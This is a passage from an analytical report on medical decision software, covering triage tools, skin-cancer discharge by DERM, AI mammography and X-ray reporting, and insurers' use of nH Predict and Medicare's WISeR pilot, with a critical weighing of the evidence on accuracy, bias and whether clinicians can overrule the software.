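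Hospitals have a financial reason to adopt such software even without that evidence. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the software's maker, estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose over six months by $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if costs rise with each visit.

### Were the nurses right to disagree?

Taylor and colleagues found that nurses who usually agreed with the software generally did better than the software alone, while those who often disagreed did worse. Following the advice may improve triage, or better nurses may reach the right answer on their own and therefore agree more often with software that is usually right. The researchers accept that they cannot tell these explanations apart.

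A nurse who is usually wrong to disagree with the software may still have saved a patient by doing so once. To separate helpful overrides from harmful ones, researchers would need to compare the software's triage level, the nurse's triage level and the patient's outcome in each case. They would also need to report overrides that raised a patient's priority separately from those that lowered it, because wrongly lowering it is usually more dangerous.

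A comparison at another health system suggests that nurses' opinions do not always add information. According to epocrates, Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%, and combining the two was no better than the model alone. In the study of gut bleeding, by contrast, the doctors knew things that the score left out. But the nurses were predicting a decision by hospital staff, which is a different skill from recognising a patient in danger.

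Ashour and El-Banna reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and found a more general lack of evidence on outcomes. The figures they gathered on cost and on fairness between groups of patients were projections, not observed results.

### Scores that allocate care

Some scores determine who gets a scarce service, which leaves clinicians less room to disagree. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as more contact with nurses. Patients with a score in the top 3% qualified automatically. Doctors were asked to consider anyone else in roughly the top half.

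The algorithm predicted medical costs, and care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill White patients, so Black patients received lower scores. At the score required for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

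Doctors corrected only a small part of the bias when they decided whom to enrol. The researchers and the manufacturer tested a version of the algorithm that instead predicted a combination of health and cost, and it reduced the bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that requires hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

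Since March 2018, a score has helped decide who receives a donated liver in the UK. Before then, a transplant centre that was offered a liver could usually choose which of its patients should have it. Now, when a liver comes from a donor who was declared brain-dead, a computer calculates a transplant benefit score for patients on the national waiting list. The score is the patient's predicted survival over the next five years with that liver, minus their predicted survival without it. The liver is offered first to any patients on a separate list for the most urgent cases, then to the patient with the highest score.

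A surgeon can refuse a liver offered to a patient, for instance because it looks unsuitable, but cannot then give it to another patient who seems to need it more. The liver goes to the next person in the national ranking. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped are still offered to centres, so surgeons have more freedom with them.

The five-year limit can work against younger patients. A 30-year-old who might live another 40 years with a new liver gets no more credit than a 65-year-old who would live for five. Doctors writing in *The Lancet* in 2023 also argued that the score produced implausible results for some patients with liver cancer. A surgeon who examines such a patient and thinks the score is wrong has no direct way to move them up the list.

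NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has reported fewer deaths on the waiting list since 2018. This is another before-and-after comparison, and changes in the supply of livers or in who joins the list could explain part of the improvement. Deaths could also fall overall while the groups that the score ranks lower wait longer.

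## Cancer services that let software replace a human check

Some cancer services have used software to remove a check that a specialist used to make. The main example is DERM, the skin lesion software from the earlier calculations, made by the London company Skin Analytics. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that 25 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England, already use it. All 18 trusts in the South East are due to introduce it from autumn 2026, which will extend it to another 9 million people.

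### How DERM discharges a patient

The patient first sees a GP, who looks at the lesion and refers them urgently if it might be cancer. The NHS then aims to diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days. A nurse, healthcare assistant or medical photographer takes pictures of the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for skin, and uploads them.

According to NICE's *The technologies*, the software assigns each lesion to one of seven categories. Three are the main skin cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma). The others are very early cancers, precancerous patches, unusual moles and benign lesions. If a lesion has features of more than one category, the software assigns it to the most serious one.

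An NHS dermatologist reviews the photographs of any lesion that the software does not label benign and decides what to do next. When the software labels a lesion benign, some trusts choose to have a dermatologist check the photographs before the patient is discharged, which is known as a second read. Others use the software autonomously, so no clinician looks at the case. The patient then receives the result with "safety-netting" advice to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes.

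A second read by the company's own dermatologist costs £17, on top of £30 for the software's assessment. The shortage of dermatologists is a stronger reason for dropping the second read. A national report in 2021 counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England and 159 full-time vacancies.

### The accuracy figures NICE considered

NICE assessed DERM in 2025. The evidence included company data from NHS services, in which the software had a sensitivity of 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma. Only about a third of the lesions in those data had outcomes usable for this calculation. NICE's *Committee discussion* also describes two studies by Marsden and colleagues that compared the software with dermatologists.

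| Study | Who assessed the lesions | Sensitivity for cancer (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsden 2024 | DERM | 94.0% (84.7% to 98.1%) | 73.3% |
| Marsden 2024 | Dermatologists viewing photographs | 97.0% (88.7% to 99.5%) | 71.9% |
| Marsden 2023 | DERM | 96.0% (92.6% to 98.0%) | 45.0% |
| Marsden 2023 | Dermatologists seeing the patient | 93.8% (90.0% to 96.3%) | 77.4% |

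NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. This is weaker than evidence that it is equally sensitive, which neither study was designed to test. The 2024 result is compatible with DERM missing 2% of cancers or missing 15%. In the 2023 study, a single dermatologist decided which unbiopsied lesions were harmless.

The difference in specificity is clearer. Of every 100 harmless lesions in the 2023 study, dermatologists who saw the patient cleared 77 and the software cleared 45. The software can still save specialists' time, because no specialist has to look at those 45 lesions.

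More recent company data help explain why specificity varies so much. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all of whom work for Skin Analytics, covers patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. The software cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of the benign lesions that a dermatologist had found worrying enough to biopsy. Specificity will therefore be low in a study with many biopsied lesions.

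The same data contain 9,643 cancers of the three main types. The published sensitivities of about 97% to 98% imply that the software labelled roughly 220 of them benign. The true number could be higher. A dermatologist gave every lesion a second read, but a lesion that the dermatologist also judged benign could count as benign without a biopsy. A cancer they both missed would then appear in the data as a correct discharge.

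Stanciuc also quotes the company's figure that DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. This is a negative predictive value, and discharging patients from the same group at random would have given a value of about 89%.

### What second readers found

At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. Most of the patients they kept in the system turned out not to have cancer, so the overturn rate overstates how often DERM was wrong. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which the health department commissioned, covered four NHS sites where second readers overturned 754 (36%) of the proposed discharges. Dermatologists at the trusts later discharged 307 of those patients. Seven had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

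The second readers therefore kept about 107 people without cancer in the system for each cancer they found. Under the threshold rule described earlier, this is worthwhile if missing one of these cancers is more than 107 times as bad as an unnecessary further assessment. That is doubtful for a low-risk basal cell carcinoma, which grows slowly and rarely spreads, but easier to argue for a melanoma.

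*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in North West England. A dermatologist remotely reviewed every discharge the software proposed. Reviewers looked at 519 lesions, including 208 whose images the software could not use. Of the other 311, they discharged 231 and sent 80 for in-person appointments. Biopsies then found four cancers among lesions that the software had called benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

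That is about one cancer per 80 of these reviewed lesions, compared with one per 300 proposed discharges in the commissioned evaluation. Both rates are based on very few cancers and leave out any cancers among the patients whom the reviewers agreed to discharge.

Earnshaw and colleagues count three more cancers that autonomous use might have missed, including an invasive melanoma. The software had labelled all three as actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch. In the pathway NICE describes, a dermatologist reviews every lesion with this label, so the software alone would not have discharged these patients. But a trust that gave precancerous patches low priority could still have diagnosed the cancers late.

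This affects the study's main result, a sensitivity of 95.3%. The published percentages imply that the software missed seven of 148 cancers, which matches the four it called benign plus the three it labelled actinic keratosis. If that label counts as a flag, the sensitivity rises to 97.3%.

The dermatologists' sensitivity in the study was 88.5%, meaning that the first diagnosis they wrote on the biopsy form was a cancer for 88.5% of the lesions that proved to be cancerous. They had been worried enough to request a biopsy in every case, so the figure does not mean that they would have sent the other 11.5% of patients home. They named the exact diagnosis in 61.6% of biopsied lesions, compared with 28.6% for the software. The software's score is low partly because it is designed to choose the more serious label when the diagnosis is uncertain. Earnshaw and colleagues worry that a dermatologist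 who sees these labels may defer to them, and suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

They conclude that removing human review may be premature. The four cancers they report support a second read and are consistent with the earlier estimate that review could raise sensitivity to about 98%. Whether that gain justifies the dermatologists' time depends partly on how else they would use it.

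### Results without a second reader

The best evidence on that point comes from two hospitals that let the software discharge patients on its own. HealthDay reports that they managed 8,391 patients this way. The software classed 37% of cases as suitable for discharge at one hospital and 32% at the other, and after exclusions the hospitals discharged 31% and 25%. Dermatologists reviewing photographs discharged about another quarter of patients at each hospital.

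Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care. The researchers estimated that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time. They found few false negatives and no adverse outcomes in the follow-up available, though this is less reassuring if the follow-up was short.

The software has not reliably shortened waits, although shorter waits are one of the main arguments for it. In *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, Carson, Fleming and colleagues (2026) examined public data from 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced an AI triage system for skin lesions. They found no consistent change in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse. This may be because the longest delays occur later, for instance while patients wait for a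 biopsy. Skin Analytics predicts from its own modelling that the South East will save 13,500 consultant hours a year, but patients will benefit only if trusts use those hours to see other people sooner.

### Lesions and patients the evidence leaves out

About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are not eligible for DERM. They include lesions under hair or nails, on the palms or soles, and on moist surfaces such as the inside of the mouth. Earnshaw's department also excluded ulcerated lesions, lesions wider than 2.3 cm and patients with four or more lesions. Patients excluded for any of these reasons still see a dermatologist or have one review their photographs. The software's accuracy figures don't apply to them, so a service that relaxed the exclusions could not assume the software would remain as sensitive.

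There is little evidence from patients with black or brown skin. No participants in Marsden's 2023 study had black skin, and only 1% did in the 2024 study. The 1,230 lesions in Earnshaw's study included 16 from patients recorded as Asian and four from patients recorded as African. Skin cancer is also much rarer in these groups, which account for less than 0.5% of UK diagnoses, so even a large study will include few cases among them.

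Skin Analytics told NICE that its software had missed no cancers in patients with the two darkest of six standard skin types, but there were too few cases for this to be strong evidence. If a tool detected all of 20 cancers, for example, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The company also argues that doctors are less accurate on darker skin, and that patients from these groups are more often put on routine waiting lists of up to 12 months. If so, the existing service may be failing them too. This is a reason to compare the software with doctors in these patients, but it doesn't show how well the software would perform.

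A photograph also shows only the lesion that the GP referred. Suppose a man visits his GP about a mole on his arm and has an early melanoma on his back that he has never noticed. The software may correctly classify the mole as benign and discharge him. A dermatologist who examined all of his skin might find the melanoma, though dermatologists rarely have time for full-body examinations. The studies measure accuracy lesion by lesion, so they would count his discharge as a success.

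A lesion that isn't cancer may still need treatment. DERM recognises only some types of benign lesion and does not diagnose inflammatory conditions. A dermatologist might identify one of these and give advice at the first appointment, but a patient discharged from the urgent pathway may have to join the routine queue. NICE's experts doubted that the software would free much capacity if many patients moved from the urgent queue to the routine one.

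### The conditions for using it

NICE's committee at first recommended more research. Some stakeholders objected that NICE had not followed its own process, and a review panel agreed. The panel decided that if the committee had applied NICE's framework for early assessments, it would have recommended DERM for use while researchers collected more evidence. NICE changed its guidance because of this ruling on how to weigh the existing evidence, not because of new data on missed cancers.

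NICE's *Recommendations* allow trusts to use DERM for three years, provided the company generates the missing evidence. A healthcare professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. For other patients, NICE lists human review as an additional protection to use when necessary. Services must also monitor the software's accuracy.

NICE also says people need to give informed consent before AI is used in their care, and should know enough about its performance and the alternatives to accept or decline. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends obtaining this consent before the software analyses the photographs. At the two hospitals with autonomous discharge, 86% of patients consented to it. NHS England also advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and to drop it once they are confident in how they use the software.

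Skin Analytics interprets the conditions narrowly. *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that only the company must generate evidence, and that NICE's risk-reduction measures are guidance they can consider locally. The company's platform can automatically send patients with darker skin to a clinician if the software would otherwise discharge them. The company says this group makes up 2% to 4% of patients, so few extra reviews are needed.

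The main study intended to fill the gaps is the University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM*. It will use the records of at least 200,000 adults at up to 16 trusts to compare four pathways: autonomous DERM, DERM with remote review by a specialist, remote review without DERM, and direct referral to a specialist. Half the patients will come from services that use DERM. The study is still being set up, so the South East may be using the software widely before there are any results. The study also won't assign patients or trusts to a pathway at random. If the trusts that chose DERM already had better photography or shorter queues, the software could appear more effective than it is.

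### What patients and dermatologists want

Patients were mostly positive about the DERM service, but many also wanted to see a dermatologist. In the commissioned evaluation, 85% of those surveyed rated AI-supported remote dermatology as good or very good, and 13% were uncomfortable with AI helping to determine their diagnosis. A second reader also reviewed these patients' cases, which reassured both patients and staff, and some staff opposed removing this step. The members of the public on NICE's committee preferred face-to-face assessment, which they considered more thorough. They also expected some patients to distrust a discharge by software alone and go back to their GP, which would cancel some of the time saved.

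Patients' answers about AI assessment depend on the alternative they are offered. In a Skin Analytics poll of 268 patients, reported in Medical Device Network's *Poll finds NHS patients would rather be assessed by AI*, 62% said they would rather have a computer assess their skin than wait weeks to see a dermatologist. Because the question paired the dermatologist with a long wait, the poll does not show that patients would prefer a computer if both were equally quick.

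The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a larger study that separated such factors by asking more than 2,300 patients, GPs and members of the public to choose between imaginary tools with different features. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, especially GPs. Participants preferred tools that a professional uses in a GP surgery to ones that patients use at home, so they wanted a clinician involved, though not necessarily a dermatologist.

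The British Association of Dermatologists supports the use of AI but wants specialists involved in choosing it. Its president, Tamara Griffiths, said the NHS needs "a clear regulatory framework and appropriate clinical input" to adopt relevant and safe tools. The association's members have an interest in keeping this work, but they also see the patients whose cancers other checks have missed.

### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

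Breast screening has much stronger evidence, from a randomised trial in Sweden called MASAI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,915 women. Half had this standard double reading. For the other half, software estimated the risk of cancer, sent lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the software-supported method cut readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

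The researchers then waited to see which women developed interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is scheduled. Counting these captures many of the missed cancers, which are hard to trace in DERM studies.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
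| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The software therefore passed, but the trial does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives, but some may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm.

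The trial is good evidence that a service can drop the second radiologist for lower-risk mammograms if the first has help from software. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers often miss the same cancers as the first, which may help explain why dropping the second reader lost so little. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen if software cleared some mammograms on its own.

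### X-rays that no radiologist reads

Software that reports normal chest X-rays autonomously would remove the only radiologist who reads them. A Danish study tested one such product, Oxipit's ChestLink, on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software missed 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones.

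It would therefore have reported 130 X-rays as normal, or 8.5% of the total, and one in 13 of those reports would have been wrong. That error rate partly reflects the mix of X-rays in the study, almost three-quarters of which were abnormal, and few of the misses were dangerous. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the software detected all but one of 617 critically abnormal X-rays (99.8%). In their original reports, the radiologists detected 93.5% of the same X-rays and missed about 40.

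For all abnormal X-rays, the figures were 99.1% for the software and 72.3% for the radiologists. This comparison is less fair to the radiologists because the study counted any long-standing change or anatomical variation as abnormal, and a radiologist may leave these out of a report as unimportant to the patient. The comparison for critical findings is more useful, and it seriously challenges the assumption that a human report is safer. But the researchers applied the software to old X-rays, so no patient's care depended on the result, and Vasilev and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

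A correct report of a normal X-ray can also give false reassurance. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the referral can recommend the scan, but software that assesses only the image cannot.

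Nash and colleagues nevertheless think autonomous reporting could reduce delays in the UK, where about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. UK regulations currently require a human to sign each report. Nash and colleagues also point out that hospitals normally find errors by having one radiologist check another's reports, which is impossible if no radiologist has read the image. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software reports as normal, which would also give trainees practice in recognising a normal chest.

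### What each service removes

The services differ in how much specialist review remains when the software gives a reassuring result.

| Service | Usual specialist check | Specialist check after a low-risk result |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in MASAI | Two radiologists read the mammogram | One radiologist reads it |
| DERM with a second read | A dermatologist sees the patient or the photographs | A dermatologist reviews the photographs |
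| DERM in autonomous use | A dermatologist sees the patient or the photographs | None |
| Autonomous X-ray reporting | A radiologist reads the X-ray | None |

The only randomised evidence for these services is for breast screening, where a radiologist is still involved in every case, so it gives little support to using DERM or ChestLink autonomously. DERM can also replace a human examination if the trust would otherwise have given the patient an appointment with a dermatologist. The other two services replace only human review of an image.

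If the software misses a cancer, the chance of a later diagnosis also depends on the service. Sweden invites women for screening at least every two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so most will have another mammogram. A patient with a normal chest X-ray result usually has a doctor who ordered it and knows the symptoms. A patient discharged by DERM has no further appointment and must notice any change in a lesion that the NHS has just called benign. In its draft guidance, NICE recorded a concern that older people and those with several lesions might be unsure how to do this. NHS England's *Exploring the future* describes one safeguard, a message some months after discharge that reminds patients to check the lesion and explains how to return.

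The GP's examination before referral also protects DERM patients, but newer products may bypass it. Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero in June, which assesses a lesion from an ordinary smartphone photograph without a dermoscope or a second review by a clinician. The company intends it for places such as pharmacies as well as GP surgeries. A customer who gets the all-clear in a pharmacy might go home without any doctor having looked at the lesion.

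## Insurers and Medicare: court records, released files and claims data

Payers decide how much care to fund and seldom dispute the diagnosis itself. Some use software to make or guide the funding decision. Few patients can afford several weeks in a nursing home, so that decision often determines whether they get the care. Most of the evidence on these systems comes from lawsuits and public-records requests.

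### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas changed how it allotted home care to disabled people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Until then, a nurse had visited each person and used her own judgement to set the weekly hours. After the change, nurses still visited and asked a long list of questions, but a formula used the answers to sort people into categories, each with a fixed number of hours. The nurse could not alter the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

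Dobbs still had a human examination, but the examiner could no longer act on what she saw. It took a lawsuit to reveal that the software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, even though the formula was a set of fixed rules with no machine learning, which should have made mistakes easy to find. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the formula because officials had adopted it without proper public notice, but the ruling did not give anyone a right to have a nurse decide.

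### How a prediction allegedly became an end date

The best-known case against an insurer concerns the nH Predict model. The family of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with Medicare and which cover about half of the people eligible for Medicare. UnitedHealth had bought nH Predict's developer, naviHealth, in 2020.

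The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes software that compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. The plaintiffs say the software uses this comparison to predict what care the patient will need, how long they will stay in a nursing home and when they should leave.

A prediction like this can be accurate and still be a bad deadline for ending payment. Suppose the software predicts 17 days for a woman in her eighties who lives alone and has broken her hip, and half of the similar patients in the database needed longer. An insurer that stopped paying for all such patients on day 17 would cut half of them off too early. The database may also understate what patients needed, if insurers stopped paying for earlier patients before those patients had recovered. The algorithm that predicted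 medical costs instead of illness had the same kind of problem.

According to the complaint, UnitedHealth set its staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the prediction. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Staff would have had practically no discretion if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

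The plaintiffs say patients rarely spent more than 14 days in a nursing home before payment denials began. Patients then had to leave, pay for their own care or appeal. Patients and doctors who asked for the nH Predict report were allegedly told it was proprietary. When patients won an appeal, the company allegedly requested new medical records from them so that it could start the process again.

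These are allegations, and some are second-hand. The complaint takes its claims about the 1% target and the dismissals from reporting by the news outlet STAT. It makes several other claims "upon information and belief", which means the plaintiffs think they are true but have no direct knowledge of them.

UnitedHealth denies the central claim. It says that nH Predict is a guide for planning a patient's care, not a tool for deciding coverage, and that only physician medical directors can refuse coverage. It has given the plaintiffs the names of the medical directors it says reviewed their cases. The dispute is therefore partly about whether those physicians reviewed the files or only signed off on the software's result.

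### What the court has decided so far

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) explains that these survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. If software made them instead, the company may have broken its own terms.

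At this stage a judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if their allegations were true, so Tunheim did not find that software had made the decisions. His ruling also narrowed the case to who made the decisions, so the plaintiffs could lose if the evidence shows that physicians genuinely decided each case but relied on a poor prediction. An insurer that promised nothing about physicians in its documents might not face this claim.

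UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused. In March 2026, the court ruled on what the company must disclose.

| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to supplant physicians | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
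| Policies and training on nursing-home claims since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says it does not use nH Predict |
| Pay, evaluation and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care | Disciplinary records of naviHealth's other staff |
| Savings it expected on post-acute care, the nursing and therapy that follow a hospital stay | The general revenue and value of its businesses |
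| The work of its internal AI Review Board on nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

The staff records matter most for determining who decided. If they show that the company punished coordinators for keeping patients past the predicted date, the company will find it hard to argue that the prediction was only a guide. But without the data and source code, the plaintiffs' experts will struggle to measure how accurate the predictions were, so even a full trial may leave the model's error rate unknown.

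The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action, on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification. UnitedHealth has until March 2027 to oppose the request, the plaintiffs may reply in April, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

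### What the 90% figure measures

News reports often repeat the complaint's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure rests on an allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed, by the insurer on internal appeal or in proceedings before a federal administrative law judge. Only appealed denials can be reversed in these ways, so the figure is at best the error rate among denials that people appealed.

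The complaint also alleges that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Those appeals would show that 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right, but the other 99,800 would remain unreviewed, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

Appealed denials also don't represent all denials. Patients are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, which raises the reversal rate. But a patient with an equally strong case may be too ill to appeal or have nobody to help, so the denials that weren't appealed probably include many mistakes too. This bias is harder to correct than the missing outcomes in the earlier skin cancer example, where the service traced a random third of the people it had discharged.

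The 0.2% figure is doubtful. The complaint takes it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare plans, by KFF, a health policy research organisation. For Medicare Advantage, KFF found that about 12% of refused prior authorization requests were appealed in 2023.

Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 81% of appealed denials in 2024, the magazine Undark reported (2026). That figure covers many insurers and treatments with no connection to nH Predict, so it is weak evidence against that model, but it is still a bad sign for the industry. If 12% of denials lead to an appeal and 81% of those appeals succeed, insurers reverse nearly one in 10 of all denials.

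A reversal does not always mean the first decision was unreasonable, since a doctor may send a missing test result with the appeal. The 90% figure also leaves out approvals. An insurer that refused 10 of 100 requests, nine of them wrongly, and correctly approved the other 90 would have decided 91 correctly.

A better way to measure wrongful denials is to have independent doctors review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this for a 2022 report and found that 13% of the denied Medicare Advantage requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Those denials dated from the first week of June 2019, and UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict that July. The 13% is therefore a useful baseline, but it does not measure wrongful denials after the software was introduced.

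### Humana, Cigna and the Senate's figures

Patients brought a similar suit against Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, in a federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. They allege that Humana also used nH Predict to end payment for rehabilitation. The lead plaintiff, JoAnne Barrows, was 86 when she broke her leg. Her doctor told her to put no weight on it for six weeks, and she says Humana notified her after about two weeks that it would stop paying. Humana has said that it keeps a "human in the loop" when it uses such tools, but as in the UnitedHealth case, a lot depends on what that person did.

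ProPublica found in 2023 that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment request they reviewed over a two-month period, according to KFF Health News. ProPublica counted more than 300,000 denials in those two months, which at 1.2 seconds each comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the procedure on a bill matches a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay, and doctors sign the mismatches in batches. It does not use machine learning. Cigna told KFF Health News that the process "is not powered by AI" and that it did not use it for prior authorization. Most of the patients affected had already had the test or treatment, so a refusal left them or their doctor with a bill. Patients sued over the system in California in 2023. It is still a clear example of a clinician signing without a meaningful review, which a law that covered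 only AI might not prevent.

The best figures on how refusals changed over time come from an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Humana's refusal rate for post-acute care in 2022 was more than 16 times its rate for all requests. When the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents from before 2019, it cited the report only to decide whether the documents were relevant.

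The doubling at UnitedHealthcare fits the plaintiffs' account, but it has other possible explanations. Insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, which made 2020 an unusually lenient year. The figures also include types of hospital where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. The report's figures for nursing homes alone are stronger evidence, because the refusal rate there rose about ninefold between 2019 and 2022. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's services and its software at the same time, and a company that wanted to spend less on nursing homes could have told its reviewers to be stricter with or without a model. The refusal rate also does not measure how many refusals were wrong.

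### How Medicare's pilot works

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorization. That changed on 1 January 2026, when the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model, under which Keith Magnuson was refused a steroid injection, is due to run for six years. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose one technology company for each state. The companies use AI to help review requests for 13 services, including spinal steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

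The cost of skin substitutes was one reason for CMS to look at these services. Traditional Medicare spent $10.3 billion on them in 2024, and the average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200, according to KFF figures cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. The pilot excludes emergency services and treatments where a delay could pose a substantial risk.

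The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the prior authorization process in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). A doctor can request approval before treating the patient. If the company approves, Medicare will generally pay. If it refuses, the doctor may resubmit the request any number of times or ask to discuss it with a reviewer. Medicare will reject a claim for treatment the company has refused to approve, but the doctor can then appeal. A doctor can also skip prior authorization and treat the patient first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, so the doctor may not be paid.

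Under WISeR, a licensed clinician must make the final decision on every refusal. The technology companies employ these clinicians, according to a CMS fact sheet for providers. The clinicians work from documents and can overrule the doctor who requested the treatment, who has usually seen the patient.

The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, while the contractors that ordinarily process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews. Suppose an injection would cost Medicare $1,000 and the company's share is 20%. The company earns $200 if it refuses the injection and the refusal stands, even if the refusal was wrong. It earns nothing if it approves the injection or the patient wins on appeal.

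CMS can pay a company less if its decisions are slow or inaccurate. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS in March 2026, says records released to it show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. In the example, the company would still receive at least $180 of its $200. CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered that quotes the released records. According to the article, the companies receive up to 25% of the savings.

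A CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that the companies "are prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates" and that several safeguards remove any incentive to refuse appropriate care. The prohibition is compatible with the actuary's warning, because a contract can forbid a bonus for refusing a certain percentage of requests and still pay more when refusals save more money. The loss of payment after a successful appeal is a real safeguard, but only when somebody appeals.

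### What the released records show

EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 more pages in October. The internal reports on how the experiment was running cover its first few months.

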